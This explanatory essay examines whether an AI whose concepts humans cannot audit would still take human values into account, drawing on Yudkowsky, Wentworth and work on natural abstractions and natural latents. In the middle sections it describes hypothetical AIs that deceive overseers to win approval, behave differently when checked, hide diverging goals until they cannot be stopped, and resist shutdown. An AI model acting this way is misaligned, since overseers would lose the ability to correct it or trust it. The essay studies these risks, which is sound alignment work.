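# Would an AI whose view of the world humans cannot audit still take human perspectives into account?

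## What the question asks

Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers adjusted during training. Training first teaches the network to predict text, and further training, called post-training, then shapes it into an assistant. Nobody specifies which concepts the network should use. Researchers can explain only some of what happens inside it, and some of them expect more capable systems to represent the world using concepts that people could not understand even with good tools. The question is whether human values and viewpoints would still influence what such an AI did.

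The worry behind the question has three steps:

1. An advanced AI thinks in concepts that humans lack.
2. Humans therefore cannot check what it thinks.
3. Human viewpoints therefore carry no weight with it.

Each step needs its own argument. The first step is a claim about what training produces, and so far it is more a possibility than a finding. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) defend it at length in *Xeno-Interpretability*, but they claim only that a model may use distinctions for which no adequate human concept exists. They leave it to experiments to determine whether any model does.

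People can check some things they cannot put into words, though step two assumes otherwise. A vet who has no idea what pain is like for a horse can still find the leg that hurts and tell whether the treatment worked. Strange concepts in one area also would not necessarily hide the rest of an AI's thinking. An AI might do physics in terms no physicist could follow and still think about people in ordinary terms.

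Step three is the weakest as it stands. Whether humans can check an AI depends on human abilities and tools, while the weight it gives to human viewpoints depends on the AI. A dog cannot follow its owner's reasons for a trip to the vet, but the owner still considers the dog's comfort. Conversely, someone might understand every word of a con artist's diary and find no concern for the victims in it. If people could not check an AI, they could not confirm that it had any regard for them or notice if that regard faded.

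Step one can also lead directly to step three, without the step about checking. An AI that lacks the concepts people use to frame their values cannot aim at those values, whether or not anyone is checking. This version of the worry is more serious, and evidence about how well humans can inspect models does not settle it.

### How a network carries concepts

A language model cuts its input into short pieces of text and turns each piece into a long list of numbers. A series of layers then processes these lists, each layer computing new lists from the old ones. Researchers call these intermediate numbers activations. At any point in the computation, they form a list *z* = (*z*₁, …, *z*ₘ), which one can picture as a point in *m*-dimensional space. The activations change with every input, while the numbers that training adjusted stay fixed when people use the model.

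Concepts show up as patterns across many activations. An early demonstration was Word2Vec, which gave each word a single list of numbers. Taking the list for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gave a result close to the list for "queen", so a relation between meanings corresponded to a particular direction. Current models also contain such directions. Pierucci and colleagues cite work by Arditi and others, who found one associated with refusing requests. Removing it made models refuse much less often, and adding it made them refuse more.

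That experiment shows how a representation differs from other patterns in the numbers. A representation is stable, tracks some regularity and affects what the model does. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, gives the example of an internal pattern for "France". Once the pattern is active, Claude can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent.

The makers of a model can print out every activation, but they lack a key to what the numbers mean. Trott, in *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?*, compares the situation with a toaster oven. Most people could not explain how one works but assume that someone can, and for language models that assumption is only partly true. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, attributes the gap in *An Alien Mind* to how the systems come about. He describes AI as "grown more than designed", the product of one simple optimization step repeated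 an enormous number of times. Nobody chose where the pattern for France should go or labelled it.

The patterns also overlap. A network can store more features than it has dimensions by letting them share the same numbers, so a single activation seldom stands for a single thing. Many methods for finding representations also need a researcher to specify in advance what to look for. A probe, for instance, is a small program that learns to detect a property from the activations, and it can learn only from examples that someone has already labelled. Interpretability, the field that tries to explain a model's internal computation in terms people understand, has made discoveries this way. But Anthropic's interpretability team still introduces its work by saying that "nobody really knows" how these models work internally.

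### What an ontology is

AI researchers use the word "ontology" to mean the set of concepts a mind uses to describe the world. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* lists some candidates, including atoms and the void, classical physics, quantum mechanics, and the everyday world of tables, chairs and people. One mind can use several of these, as when a physicist thinks of a table sometimes as atoms and sometimes as furniture. The essay uses chess to show how much someone's concepts affect what they see. A person who knows the game sees a pawn and its possible moves where someone else sees a small piece of carved wood, and nobody would invent the concept of a pawn without first having the game.

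An agent's ontology affects its values because its goals refer to things in its own picture of the world. An AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible would need some concept of a paperclip. An AI has regard for humans if it gives weight to human values or viewpoints when it chooses what to do. Such an AI would likewise need something in its ontology that stands for people or for what they want.

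### Three meanings of "cannot audit"

Auditing a model means checking what it represents and what causes it to act, using evidence from its internals, its reasoning or its behaviour. The claim that humans cannot do this may mean that nobody has yet interpreted the relevant part of the model. Researchers are in a similar position with sperm-whale calls. They have found rhythm, ornament and combinations of recurring parts in the calls, but still do not know what most of them are for. Better methods and more work might solve this kind of problem.

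It may also mean that a reading exists in principle but is too long or too laborious for anyone to use. Pierucci and colleagues illustrate this by counting. If a network has *N* possible internal states, there are 2ᴺ ways to divide them into two groups, and someone could always specify a division by listing which states fall in which group. For ten units that are each either on or off, the list has 1,024 entries. For a thousand units, it would have more entries than the observable universe has atoms. The counting shows that a description can exist in principle and still be too long to use. It does not show that real models are this hard to describe, because most of these divisions play no part in anything the network does.

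An AI's reasoning can be too long to audit even when every sentence is in plain English. In 2026 the evaluation group METR investigated an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which roughly 700 AI agents took part. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out in words before it answers or acts. According to Pierucci and colleagues, the volume of material made it harder to work out what had happened.

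The strongest meaning of "cannot audit" is that no translation into human concepts exists. Eliezer Yudkowsky describes this case in *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons for pessimism published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He writes that a model's numbers are opaque, and that what lies behind them would very likely not translate into comprehensible human thinking "even if we could see past" them. In practice, it may be hard to tell an untranslatable concept from one that would take very long to teach. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* imagines a present-day physicist who arrives in the year 500 with electronics and struggles to explain how they work. A patient pupil might understand them after twenty years.

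Researchers could still partly audit a model that used a concept with no translation. Pierucci and colleagues separate locating a representation from interpreting it. Researchers might find a pattern, measure when it is active and learn what the model does when they suppress it, without being able to say what it stands for. Whether that partial audit is enough depends on what they need to know.

### Four ways of not counting

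Human perspectives could drop out of an AI's decisions for quite different reasons.

Human perspectives might be *unrepresented*, with nothing in the AI's ontology that stands for them. Suppose a town council moves its rubbish collection to nine in the morning, unaware that one street is full of night-shift nurses. The council never considered the nurses' sleep, which is different from considering it and deciding it was unimportant. This looks like the least likely case for models that learn mostly from human writing, since human categories are everywhere in that writing.

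The AI might *misrepresent* human perspectives, like a nephew who throws his aunt a surprise party because he wrongly believes she loves surprises. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (Wentworth, 2024) describes an AI that cares about keeping humans around but has its own alien concept of "humans". It could replace people with something that fits its concept but not ours and takes fewer resources to maintain.

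Human perspectives might be *disregarded*, meaning that the AI represents them correctly but gives them no weight. A telemarketer who rings at dinnertime, for example, knows that nobody wants the call but calls anyway. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Joe Carlsmith recalls an old phrase for this, the genie who "knows but doesn't care".

Or humans might be *unconsulted*, like a father whose grown children choose a care home for him, thinking hard about what he would like but never asking him. Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, imagines humans who serve ants in a similar way. They have given up on asking the ants about matters no ant could grasp, such as travel near the speed of light. Instead, a council interprets what the ants would want if they understood.

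Some of these cases are hard to tell apart from outside. The aunt cannot tell from the party whether her nephew misjudged her or simply wanted a party, and if she asks whether he cares about her, he will sincerely say yes. But misrepresentation calls for a better concept of what people want, while disregard calls for different motives. The case of the unconsulted father shows that it is possible to take human values into account without considering human viewpoints, since his interests weigh heavily in the choice of home even though his opinion of it is ignored.

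### What "alien" means

Writers on AI use the word "alien" in several senses, and mixing them up causes much confusion. In Pachocki's essay, it means that machine intelligence comes from a process unlike the one that produced human minds, and that it surpasses people on some tasks before others, so no single scale compares the two. Pachocki concludes that we cannot assume such a system holds to human principles by default. That conclusion does not depend on the system having concepts that people could never grasp.

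An AI's goals can also be alien, though they may be easy to state. One commenter on Wentworth's essay mentions a robot whose only aim is to minimize the amount of blue in the universe, a goal that a child could understand but hardly anyone would share. Some researchers consider a more troubling possibility, that the friendly assistant is a role played by an underlying network with inscrutable aims of its own.

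Step one of the worry requires alien concepts, which are distinctions that a model uses and that people cannot adequately express. Ideas that humans were unlikely to think of but can follow once they see them, such as a surprising proof, are not alien in this sense. An AI with alien origins and abilities could still share our concepts, and its goals could be the same as ours or dreadful.

### The four positions

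Wentworth reads Yudkowsky as holding that an advanced AI's concepts will be fundamentally alien where it matters, so the AI would misrepresent human values or not represent them at all. Wentworth thinks it more likely that the structure of the world leads many different minds to form the same concepts, known as natural abstractions, and that a strong AI would therefore have counterparts to most human concepts. A third position is that having these concepts does little to determine whether an AI considers people, because it may understand them very well and still disregard them unless it is motivated to take them into account. Conitzer argues that even an AI built to do what people want could face options that human concepts barely fit, and that people would have little useful guidance to give about them.

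## The case that alien concepts would shut human values out

Yudkowsky claims in item 33 of *AGI Ruin*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in 2022, that an AI's concepts would not translate into ours. He writes that an AI is "utterly alien on a staggering scale" and gives GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, as an example. He cites no experiment and instead argues from what a network can and cannot learn from human writing.

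### What text leaves out

In Yudkowsky's account, most of the thinking behind a sentence is never written down, so no dataset contains it. A network that learns to produce such sentences has to develop its own machinery, which need not resemble a brain.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at MIRI, develop the point in *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine an actress who learns to predict every drunk in a particular bar without getting drunk herself. If someone kept adjusting her brain to improve her predictions, the adjustments would tend to keep her sober, because a drunk actress would start confusing one drunk with another. People often predict each other by imagining themselves in the other person's place, which works because they have the same kind of brain.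 A language model starts out with nothing like a human brain, so Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to find some other method.

The actress analogy is a better argument for strange motives than for strange concepts. It supports the view that a model could portray kindness without being kind, but gives little reason to think that the model has no concept of kindness. The actress could not predict a whole bar of drunks without an excellent grasp of drunkenness, and a model that predicts human writing well has to keep track of what people want, however it works internally.

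Yudkowsky and Soares also collect examples of odd model behaviour in *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept walling Minecraft players into a small box to protect them from threats. GPT-5 wrote tortured prose that other language models called delightful. The GPT-5 case comes closest to what item 33 describes, because several models seemed to share a standard of good writing that people do not. But people easily noticed the difference, and Yudkowsky and Soares accept that nobody knows how much these models have in common with the much smarter ones they fear.

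### Wentworth's reconstruction

Wentworth gives a fuller version of the argument in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, although he doubts its premise. He asks what he would have to change in his own beliefs to become as pessimistic as Yudkowsky, and finds that giving up his belief in natural abstractions would nearly be enough. He warns that the resulting story is oversimplified and told in his own terms.

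Wentworth's story begins with AIs so much better than people at pursuing goals that people have no power to bargain with them. It then supposes that human concepts have no faithful and robust translation into such an AI's ontology, perhaps because the translation would be too long to fit in the system.

Most plans for making the AI safe then fail because it lacks human concepts. Nobody can give it human values, because it has no way to represent them. Asking it to follow instructions, or to do what people mean, fails too, because the instructions consist of human concepts. If a hospital told such an AI to keep its patients comfortable, the AI would act on some pattern of its own that had matched "comfortable" in the cases it had seen. Researchers who looked inside it would find patterns that roughly tracked human concepts but stopped tracking them in new situations. Better tools would not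 help much, because the concepts the researchers were looking for would not be there. And if the AI had a goal of keeping humans around, it would keep whatever fitted its own category of "humans".

Wentworth reports that Yudkowsky has some hope for corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down, because the idea may be simple enough to carry over into a very alien set of concepts. The hope is slim, because Yudkowsky also writes in MIRI's list that corrigibility conflicts with goal-directed reasoning, and that he and his colleagues tried and failed to find a coherent formula for an agent that would let people switch it off.

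A mismatch between an AI's concepts and ours could go unnoticed for years, because the AI's category of "humans" might include everyone now alive and exclude every chair and dog. The trouble would start once the AI could remake the world. It would then look for the best fit to its category, or the one that took the fewest resources, and that might be something no one had thought to check. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this in *Taking the AI's Perspective* with an experiment from the late 1970s, in which the biologist Michael Wade and his colleagues bred beetles under conditions that favoured groups whose numbers stayed low. Some beetles became worse at laying eggs, some took longer to grow up, and some became cannibals with a preference for larvae, where one might have hoped for beetles that ate modestly. The experiment isn't evidence about which concepts an AI would form, but it is a warning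 that a powerful search can turn up unwelcome results when it has only a rough description of what people want.

Wentworth adds that the AI's ontology would become more alien as it became more capable. A change of concepts, which researchers call an ontological crisis, could undo a translation that had worked until then. A clever AI would also foresee that its goals would diverge from ours, and would have reason to hide this until people could no longer stop it.

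Wentworth considers a 99% chance of doom reasonable if human concepts really are untranslatable, but he gives only about a 10 to 20% chance that Yudkowsky is basically right about the concepts. Together, these figures still imply a substantial risk, about 10 to 20%, that AI ends in catastrophe for this reason, assuming that somebody builds AIs of the kind he describes.

### When the translation is merely long

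Wentworth says that his main simplification was assuming that no translation exists. In the more realistic version, a faithful translation exists, but it is long in the AI's internal language, and people would need great precision to get it into the AI.

A standard simplified model of learning shows why length would matter. The learner considers many possible concepts and gives the shorter ones a head start. Each extra bit of length halves a concept's starting weight, so a concept that takes *L* bits to write down starts with a weight of 2⁻ᴸ. Suppose that the faithful version of "comfortable" takes 60 bits in the AI's internal language, while a proxy, such as "does not report any pain", takes 40. These numbers are invented, but they give starting odds for the faithful concept of

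2⁻⁶⁰ / 2⁻⁴⁰ = 2⁻²⁰ ≈ 1 to 1,000,000.

Each bit of evidence for the faithful concept doubles its odds. Twenty bits would make the two concepts equally likely, and another seven would make the faithful one more than a hundred times as likely as the other.

Twenty bits is very little data, less than a computer normally uses to store three letters. But evidence counts only if the two concepts predict different things. Most patients who report no pain are comfortable, and a million such cases would not shift the odds, because both concepts predict the same label. A patient who is in agony but too heavily sedated to speak is much more informative. Suppose the faithful concept gives a 99% chance that the overseers will label this patient "uncomfortable", and the proxy gives 1%. If they do, the odds shift toward the faithful concept by a factor of 99, or about 6.6 bits. Three independent cases like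 this would almost close a million-to-one gap.

So the argument depends on whether overseers can find such cases and label them correctly. Finding them is hard if nobody can read the proxy, because nobody knows where it goes wrong. In the hospital, someone might think of testing it on sedated patients. The right test for an AI that could redesign the human body would be harder to think of, and nobody could run it safely.

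Labelling examples is hard because people make mistakes, often the same ones. Random mistakes would only slow the learning down. But suppose a treatment looks soothing and actually hurts, so the overseers consistently approve of it. A concept like "whatever the overseers would call comfortable" then predicts their labels better than actual comfort does, and every further label counts against the faithful concept. Yudkowsky makes this point in MIRI's list and adds that an AI could learn to win approval by deceiving the overseers. They would also have to judge plans whose consequences they could not follow. An AI that knew when people were checking it could give the answers they hoped for.

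An AI with a mistaken belief about the world, such as how bridges stay up, will make bad predictions, and training will correct them. But an AI with the wrong aim can still predict the world perfectly well, so nothing it observes gives it a reason to change that aim. People, or something they have set up, have to correct it.

The 60-bit figure is the weak point of the calculation. Nobody has measured the length of a human concept in an AI's internal language, and real training may not weigh concepts the way the calculation assumes. The length also depends on what the AI has already learned. If it has a good concept of comfort because it needed one to predict what patients write, a goal could refer to that concept in a few bits.

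Yudkowsky and Soares accept something similar in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*. They write that nobody would have to list every human value, because an AI could in principle aim at whatever people are trying to achieve. They still think this would be hard to get right. An AI that cared about "free people getting what they want" might grant every wish, including somebody's wish for humanity to die. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or decide that nearly all living things count as people and build a paradise for nematodes. Joe Carlsmith disputes that the aim has to be so exact, arguing that an AI with fairly alien motives could still be safe.

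### An AI that simulates physics

Ozzie Gooen, commenting on Wentworth's essay, asked why this would be a problem for a superhuman AI. Such an AI would surely understand how people see the world, and whether it acted on that understanding would depend on what it wanted.

Wentworth replied with a deliberately extreme example, an AI that predicts everything by simulating quantum fields, which physicists use to describe matter at the smallest scales. The simulation would include people, since people are made of matter, but the AI would never sort the world into people, companies and promises. It could pass an exam without considering what the questions meant, by simulating how the grader would react to various marks on the paper and making the marks that earned the best grade.

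Gooen doubted that this mattered, because an AI that could always predict whether people would call something a company, or accept a plan for it, could run the company in a way they would accept. Wentworth answered that the AI would also represent its *goal* in terms of quantum fields, so it might predict perfectly what people would accept and still aim at something else.

Another commenter, dxu, explained how that could happen. Suppose that a philosopher judges the AI's answers during training, and the AI learns to give answers that she approves of. In a world of quantum fields, many patterns accompany her approval, such as the sound in the air in front of her and the charge in the computer that stores her verdicts. An AI that aimed at either of these would do just as well in training as one that aimed at her approval. If the philosopher then goes home and somebody wipes the computer, the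 AI still has a definite goal and can pursue it as hard as before, but the goal no longer has anything to do with what she would think. The AI's physics is as accurate as ever, so its predictions would not reveal the problem, and neither would tests on fresh examples if she was there to judge those too.

Ebenezer Dukakis, also in the comments, doubted that training would produce such a system. To predict the next word of a philosophy book, the AI would have to work out the author's words from its simulation. After doing this for a great many authors, it should become very good at inferring people's opinions from quantum fields, whether or not those people were present. Dukakis also suspected that the problem came from the AI knowing too much about the circumstances of its own training, which could happen to an AI with ordinary concepts.

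That seems partly right. An AI with ordinary concepts could also confuse what the philosopher thinks with what her computer records, but "what she thinks" is a short and obvious idea for it, so it has a good chance of settling on that one. The quantum simulator has no short way to refer to a person, so her opinion is no easier for it to pick out than the air in front of her. The example shows that an AI could predict people perfectly without using any of their concepts to set its goals. It does not show that this is likely, and dxu agreed that no computer could run the simulation.

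### Which concepts Yudkowsky expects to differ

Yudkowsky replied to Wentworth's essay the day after it appeared, taking a milder position than in item 33. He expected an AI's ontology to overlap noticeably with ours where it only has to predict the natural world, and said he would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons. He expected less overlap for concepts about actions and what one can do with things.

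Yudkowsky expected the least overlap for what he calls reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend partly on the make-up of whoever is using them. His example is "easy to understand". People find a thing easy if it takes them little effort, but an AI may have nothing that corresponds to effort. It might instead sort problems by how well each of seven methods works on them. Even so, he said this concept might be general enough for an AI to have a counterpart.

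People tend not to notice which of their concepts are reflective. A joke seems funny in itself, the way a stone is heavy, but a creature with a different brain might not find it funny. Yudkowsky and Wentworth both consider human values heavily reflective. Wentworth points out that much of what people value is their own experience, such as delight or freedom from pain. Another commenter gave the examples of awe and laughter, which evolution produced in us and few other kinds of mind might share.

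The graded version is easier to believe than item 33, but it is less comforting than it sounds. An AI that shared our concepts of electrons and steel but not of delight or pain would have the concepts it needed to build almost anything, but would lack some of those we use to judge what is worth building.

But an outsider may still be able to learn a reflective concept. A doctor who has never had a migraine can learn which patients have one, what makes it worse and how badly they want it to stop, though not by introspection alone. Dukakis made a similar point about an intelligent alien species, whose values a human could probably learn to predict without sharing them. Like the doctor, an AI would have to learn about human values from evidence about humans, and people have written a great deal about what they value.

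Yudkowsky also said that his disagreement with Wentworth was probably more about how to aim an AI than about its concepts. Even if an AI's concepts could express what its builders wanted fairly briefly, he doubted that current training methods could reliably make the AI pursue it. Evidence that AIs share human concepts would therefore not have made him optimistic by itself. Wentworth replied that he had no faith in current training methods either. He hopes instead for techniques that would identify an AI's internal search process and give it a new target.

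### How different is too different?

Humans differ in their concepts too. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, asked Yudkowsky whether two random people would face the same problem. His own idea of being helpful is not exactly Yudkowsky's, so he asked whether it would end in disaster if he became enormously powerful and sincerely tried to help Yudkowsky. A commenter called MondSemmel answered that humans should have similar concepts because their brains are similar, whereas an AI has a very different architecture. Kokotajlo took this to mean that the difference was one of degree and asked how much would be too much, a good question that the argument leaves unanswered. Part of the danger in his example comes from the power he would have. People can usually tell a friend that he has the wrong idea of "helpful" before he does much harm.

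The most extreme premise is that the AI has no access to human concepts. David Jilk pointed out that such an AI could not read our books. It would have to discover electrons through its own experiments, which take time, and it would be bad at manipulating people because it would not understand them. People might have decades to unplug it. This objection does not apply to the quantum simulator, which can predict people without understanding their language, but nobody can build one. Real language models learn physics from human writing, which also contains a lot of information about what humans want.

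Charlie Steiner argued that understanding humans would not settle what they want, because identifying a system's goals requires interpretation. A thermostat could be said to want the room, only its own sensor, or the whole world to be at 20 degrees, and no fact about the thermostat decides between these. Steiner thinks we would look like thermostats to a superintelligence. A commenter, cubefox, objected that humans, unlike thermostats, have goals that clearly rule some situations out. This seems right for the cases that matter most, since no sensible interpretation of what people want includes their extinction. Steiner's point is stronger where people are unsure what they want.

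Some commenters thought the evidence had already gone against Yudkowsky. Roger Dearnaley pointed out that Anthropic had extracted patterns from one of its Claude models and found the Golden Gate Bridge associated with Alcatraz, San Francisco and tourist destinations, much as it would be for a person. Leo Gao, who led similar work on GPT-4, warned that such patterns were often harder to interpret than they looked. He and his colleagues had found a neuron in GPT-2 that seemed to stand for the word "stop", but it ignored most uses of the word and responded to phrases like "don't stop" and "won't stop". People can still understand that concept, though it isn't the one Gao's team first thought they had found. The bridge example is evidence against the claim that nothing in a model would translate well, but not against Yudkowsky's graded version, which would lead one to expect overlap for bridges.

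Lucius Bushnaq offered a reason to expect an AI's concepts to overlap with ours on human values. An AI that has to predict people will find it useful to represent what they are trying to achieve, including ideals they fail to live up to. Bushnaq compares this to predicting students' mistakes in a maths problem, which is easier for someone who knows the right answer. But he sees little reason to think the AI's own values would have much to do with its representation of ours. He still thinks the representation would be worth having, because researchers would have a starting point if they could find it inside the model and also learned how to give an AI a goal of their choosing.

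## The case that capable minds share concepts

Wentworth doubts that an AI's concepts would be alien, because he thinks the world favours some concepts over others. His *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) divides this hypothesis into three claims. The first is that most physical systems affect distant things through only a few of their properties, so a short summary is enough to predict those effects. The second is that many kinds of mind will learn roughly the same summaries. The third is that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and speech.

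A gear, for example, contains a vast number of jostling atoms, but predicting what the gearbox will do requires only the gear's angle. When balls bounce around in a box without losing energy, their collisions soon erase all trace of where each one started. The total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box stay the same, so a few numbers are enough to describe a gas, and an alien physicist would find no better summary.

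Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, point to the way children learn words. A baby can learn a new word from a handful of examples, although there are countless ways to group the things it has seen. So the baby must already have a short list of likely meanings before it hears the word. Wentworth and Lorell also cite signs that separately trained neural networks develop similar representations.

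In the comments on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth adds that natural concepts are separate, with no continuous range between them. People on a tropical island may have no concept of snow, and people in the Arctic may distinguish several kinds, but no two people have concepts of snow that differ only slightly. Their definitions may differ, but he regards definitions as rough attempts to describe concepts people already have. For example, when microscopes showed that wood consists of cells, nobody concluded that what they had been calling trees were something else.

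If Wentworth is right about this, the million-to-one gap in the hospital example would probably shrink, because the word "comfortable" could refer to only a few concepts. The gap might not disappear, since "does not report any pain" looks like a natural concept too.

### What shared concepts would make possible

If an AI had concepts close to ours, researchers could try to find the ones that human values refer to, such as friends, trees and homes, and build a goal from them. AISafety.info, a website that explains AI safety to newcomers, adds that an AI lacking a natural concept should need little data to learn it. *Convergence of abstractions* describes a similar plan, in which a fairly simple decision-making system would aim at whatever the AI's model of the world represents as human values. It presents this as one stage of a longer programme and as far from sufficient for safety.

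Researchers would also have a better chance of understanding what an AI was thinking. Wentworth hopes for what he calls an abstraction thermometer, a tool that would find the natural concepts in any environment and display them in a standard form. He would test the hypothesis by pointing the tool at the real world and seeing whether people recognized the concepts it found.

Wentworth does not think shared concepts would make an AI safe. If its makers could specify "a strawberry on a plate" exactly, the AI would produce a real strawberry and not something that merely passed for one. But it might still knock over vases, or take over the world, to get the strawberry there.

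### A theorem about shared variables

Wentworth and Lorell ask when one observer can be sure that another has the information behind one of her concepts, whatever his mind is like inside. Their observers, Alice and Bob, have each built a model of the same data, which comes in two parts, *A* and *B*. The models use latent variables, quantities that the observers infer instead of seeing directly, such as the temperature of a gas. The theorem needs two definitions:

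- A variable *M* **mediates** between *A* and *B* if, for someone who knows *M*, learning *A* gives no further information about *B*. In symbols, P(A, B | M) = P(A | M) × P(B | M).
- A variable *R* is **redundant** if *A* alone is enough to work out *R*, and so is *B* alone. In symbols, R = f(A) = g(B).

If *A* and *B* are two small patches from a photograph of a bicycle, the bicycle's colour is redundant, because either patch shows it.

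The theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant variable. Suppose Bob knows *M* but still can't tell whether the bicycle is red or blue. Seeing patch *A* would show him the colour, and he could then predict the colour of patch *B*. But *M* is a mediator, so once he knows *M*, he should learn nothing new about *B* from *A*. So *M* must already determine the colour.

The result survives small errors. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* restates it using entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits, and a short proof of this kind gives

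H(R | M) ≤ I(A; B | M) + H(R | A) + H(R | B).

The left side is the uncertainty about *R* left once *M* is known. The first term on the right is the information *A* and *B* still give about each other once *M* is known, and the other two are each the uncertainty about *R* left after seeing one part of the data. If all three terms on the right are small, *M* nearly determines *R*.

Wentworth and Lorell call a variable a natural latent if it both mediates and is redundant. If Alice's variable is a natural latent and Bob's variables mediate between *A* and *B*, Bob's model must contain enough information to work out Alice's variable. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* presents this as a way to connect a human's model to a neural network's, because simple conditions on one mind's variables let us infer something about the inside of another.

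No other mediator of Alice's comes with this guarantee. Bob might use the raw contents of *A* as his latent variable, since someone who knows all of *A* can learn nothing more from it about *B*. Or he might use the raw contents of *B*. Alice can be sure of her variable in both cases only if it can be worked out from *A* alone and from *B* alone, which is what redundancy means.

### Two batches of coin flips

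Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, and then another 1,000 times. If the coin lands heads 65% of the time, the share of heads in each batch will typically miss the true value by about √(0.65 × 0.35 / 1000) ≈ 0.015, so either batch gives nearly the same estimate of the bias. Someone who already knows the bias can't use the first batch to predict the second any better. These two properties make the bias roughly a natural latent.

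Alice's model contains an estimate of the coin's bias. Bob has never thought about bias and only remembers every flip in the first batch. The theorem implies that Bob's list must contain the information in Alice's estimate, and anyone could recover it by counting the heads. But a researcher who searched Bob's memory for a number near 0.65 would not find one. Two observers with very different internals must both carry information about the bias, but one may carry it only as facts from which someone could calculate the bias.

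Wentworth and Lorell calculate the error for a simpler variable, whether most of the flips in the first batch were heads. They assume that every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand. Someone who has seen only the second batch then has an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the answer, nearly all of it from coins that are close to fair. Someone who has seen the first batch knows the answer exactly. If Bob's variables make the two batches independent, then by the formula above he has at most 0 + 0 + 0.058 bits of uncertainty, compared with one bit for a fair coin toss. The general form of their theorem gives a looser limit of about 0.12 bits.

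The bias itself fits the definitions less well. Rounded to the nearest tenth, it can usually be determined from either batch, but it does not explain everything the batches share, because biases of 0.56 and 0.64 both round to 0.6. Rounded to the nearest thousandth, it explains almost everything they share, but it cannot be determined from either batch. Wentworth and Lorell had earlier used a looser definition that allowed for this kind of uncertainty but guaranteed less. They thought they had proved that a strict natural latent exists wherever a looser one does, but an update to their post introducing *Natural Latents* reports a fatal flaw in that proof. This matters beyond coins because people learn most everyday concepts from limited samples.

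### What the theorem covers

*Natural Latents: The Concepts* extends the idea to dogs. A thousand dogs chosen at random would give a decent picture of what dogs are like in general, and so would another thousand. Someone who already knew those general facts would learn almost nothing more about the second group by studying the first. The general properties of dogs are therefore roughly a natural latent, and anyone who can fully explain what the two groups have in common must know those properties.

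Bob's list of coin flips shows that a mind can have the information without having the concept. Wentworth and Lorell offer two reasons to expect real minds would often form the concept too. A natural latent is the smallest summary that accounts for the link between two parts of the data, so a mind that can pass along only limited information has a reason to use it. It also contains everything that each part reveals on its own, which makes it useful to a mind that cannot rely on any single input. They present these reasons as intuitions and have not proved them.

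The theorem also requires Alice and Bob to agree on how to divide the data into parts and to make the same predictions about those parts. They can disagree about everything else. An AI might agree with people about how dogs behave but predict the effects of a new drug far better than any chemist. The theorem could then apply to the concept of a dog, but it would not cover the concepts the AI uses to predict the drug's effects.

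Two minds whose predictions differ only slightly can have very different natural latents. In *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024), Wentworth and Lorell imagine a cable that carries million-bit messages. Alice is almost certain that it delivers them perfectly, and Bob is almost certain that it delivers random noise, but each gives the other's view a chance of about one in a quadrillion. By a standard measure, their predictions differ by only about 50 bits, which is tiny compared with the length of a message. Yet Alice's natural latent is the whole message, while Bob's is empty.

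A commenter replied that Alice and Bob believe in very different worlds, and that the gap between human experience and an AI's training data is probably not of this kind. Wentworth and Lorell also found a way to choose variables that have similar implications for the data, but the limit on the error grows with the number of parts. The example seems contrived, but it shows that two minds can make nearly the same predictions without having nearly the same concepts.

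The theorem does not show that human values are natural latents. To show that, someone would have to find separate parts of the world that each reveal what people value and that have nothing else in common.

### What a model learns from human writing

Language models have another reason to share human concepts, whether or not nature favours them. John Maxwell, commenting on Wentworth's essay, imagines a system that learns to predict the English captions of pictures. It has to sort what it sees into the categories that English speakers use, because the captions use those categories. Similarly, a model will have trouble predicting a bank's letter about a mortgage unless it keeps track of who owes money to whom, even though physics does not single out mortgages.

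Another commenter pointed out that an arbitrary concept can become useful to everyone once enough influential people act on it. A national border may be only a line two diplomats drew on a map, but anyone who wants to predict where customs officers will stand needs to know where the border is.

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) describes human writing as one of several layers of environment that minds may share. Aliens who lived under the same physics would probably discover arithmetic and geometry. If they were also about our size and did similar things, they would probably have concepts like containers, paths and tools. If they studied Earth or learned from human data, they might also understand money, smiles and promises.

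This argument is more useful than the theorem for human values, because it covers categories peculiar to humans. But a model may use those categories only to predict people, and use different ones to plan. Models should also be less likely to adopt human categories if developers rely more on training by trial and error, where a model gets credit for completing a task and no human text shows it how to think about the problem.

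### Whether concepts depend on purposes

*Abstractions are not Natural* argues that minds share concepts mainly because the minds are alike. It illustrates this with a game on a grid of 36 black or white squares. One player scores points for making the top half black and the bottom half white. Another scores points for making the outer rim white and the middle black. Both see the same grid and have the same limited memory, but the first player will find it useful to think in terms of halves, and the second in terms of a rim and a middle.

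Human cultures can also differ in this way. One of Wentworth's commenters describes traditional Polynesian navigators, who follow a voyage by picturing a third island and tracking its position against the stars. Some Western anthropologists thought this island was an emergency refuge, although it might not exist. The navigators found Western maps, drawn as if from above, just as baffling.

Wentworth replies that purposes affect which natural concepts a mind uses, but not which ones are available. A mind with narrow abilities may need only a few of these concepts, while a mind that can handle almost any task will need nearly all of them. People cannot see infrared light or radio waves, but they found both concepts useful as their abilities grew. He accepts that the hypothesis would be false if highly capable systems with different goals did not converge on the same concepts.

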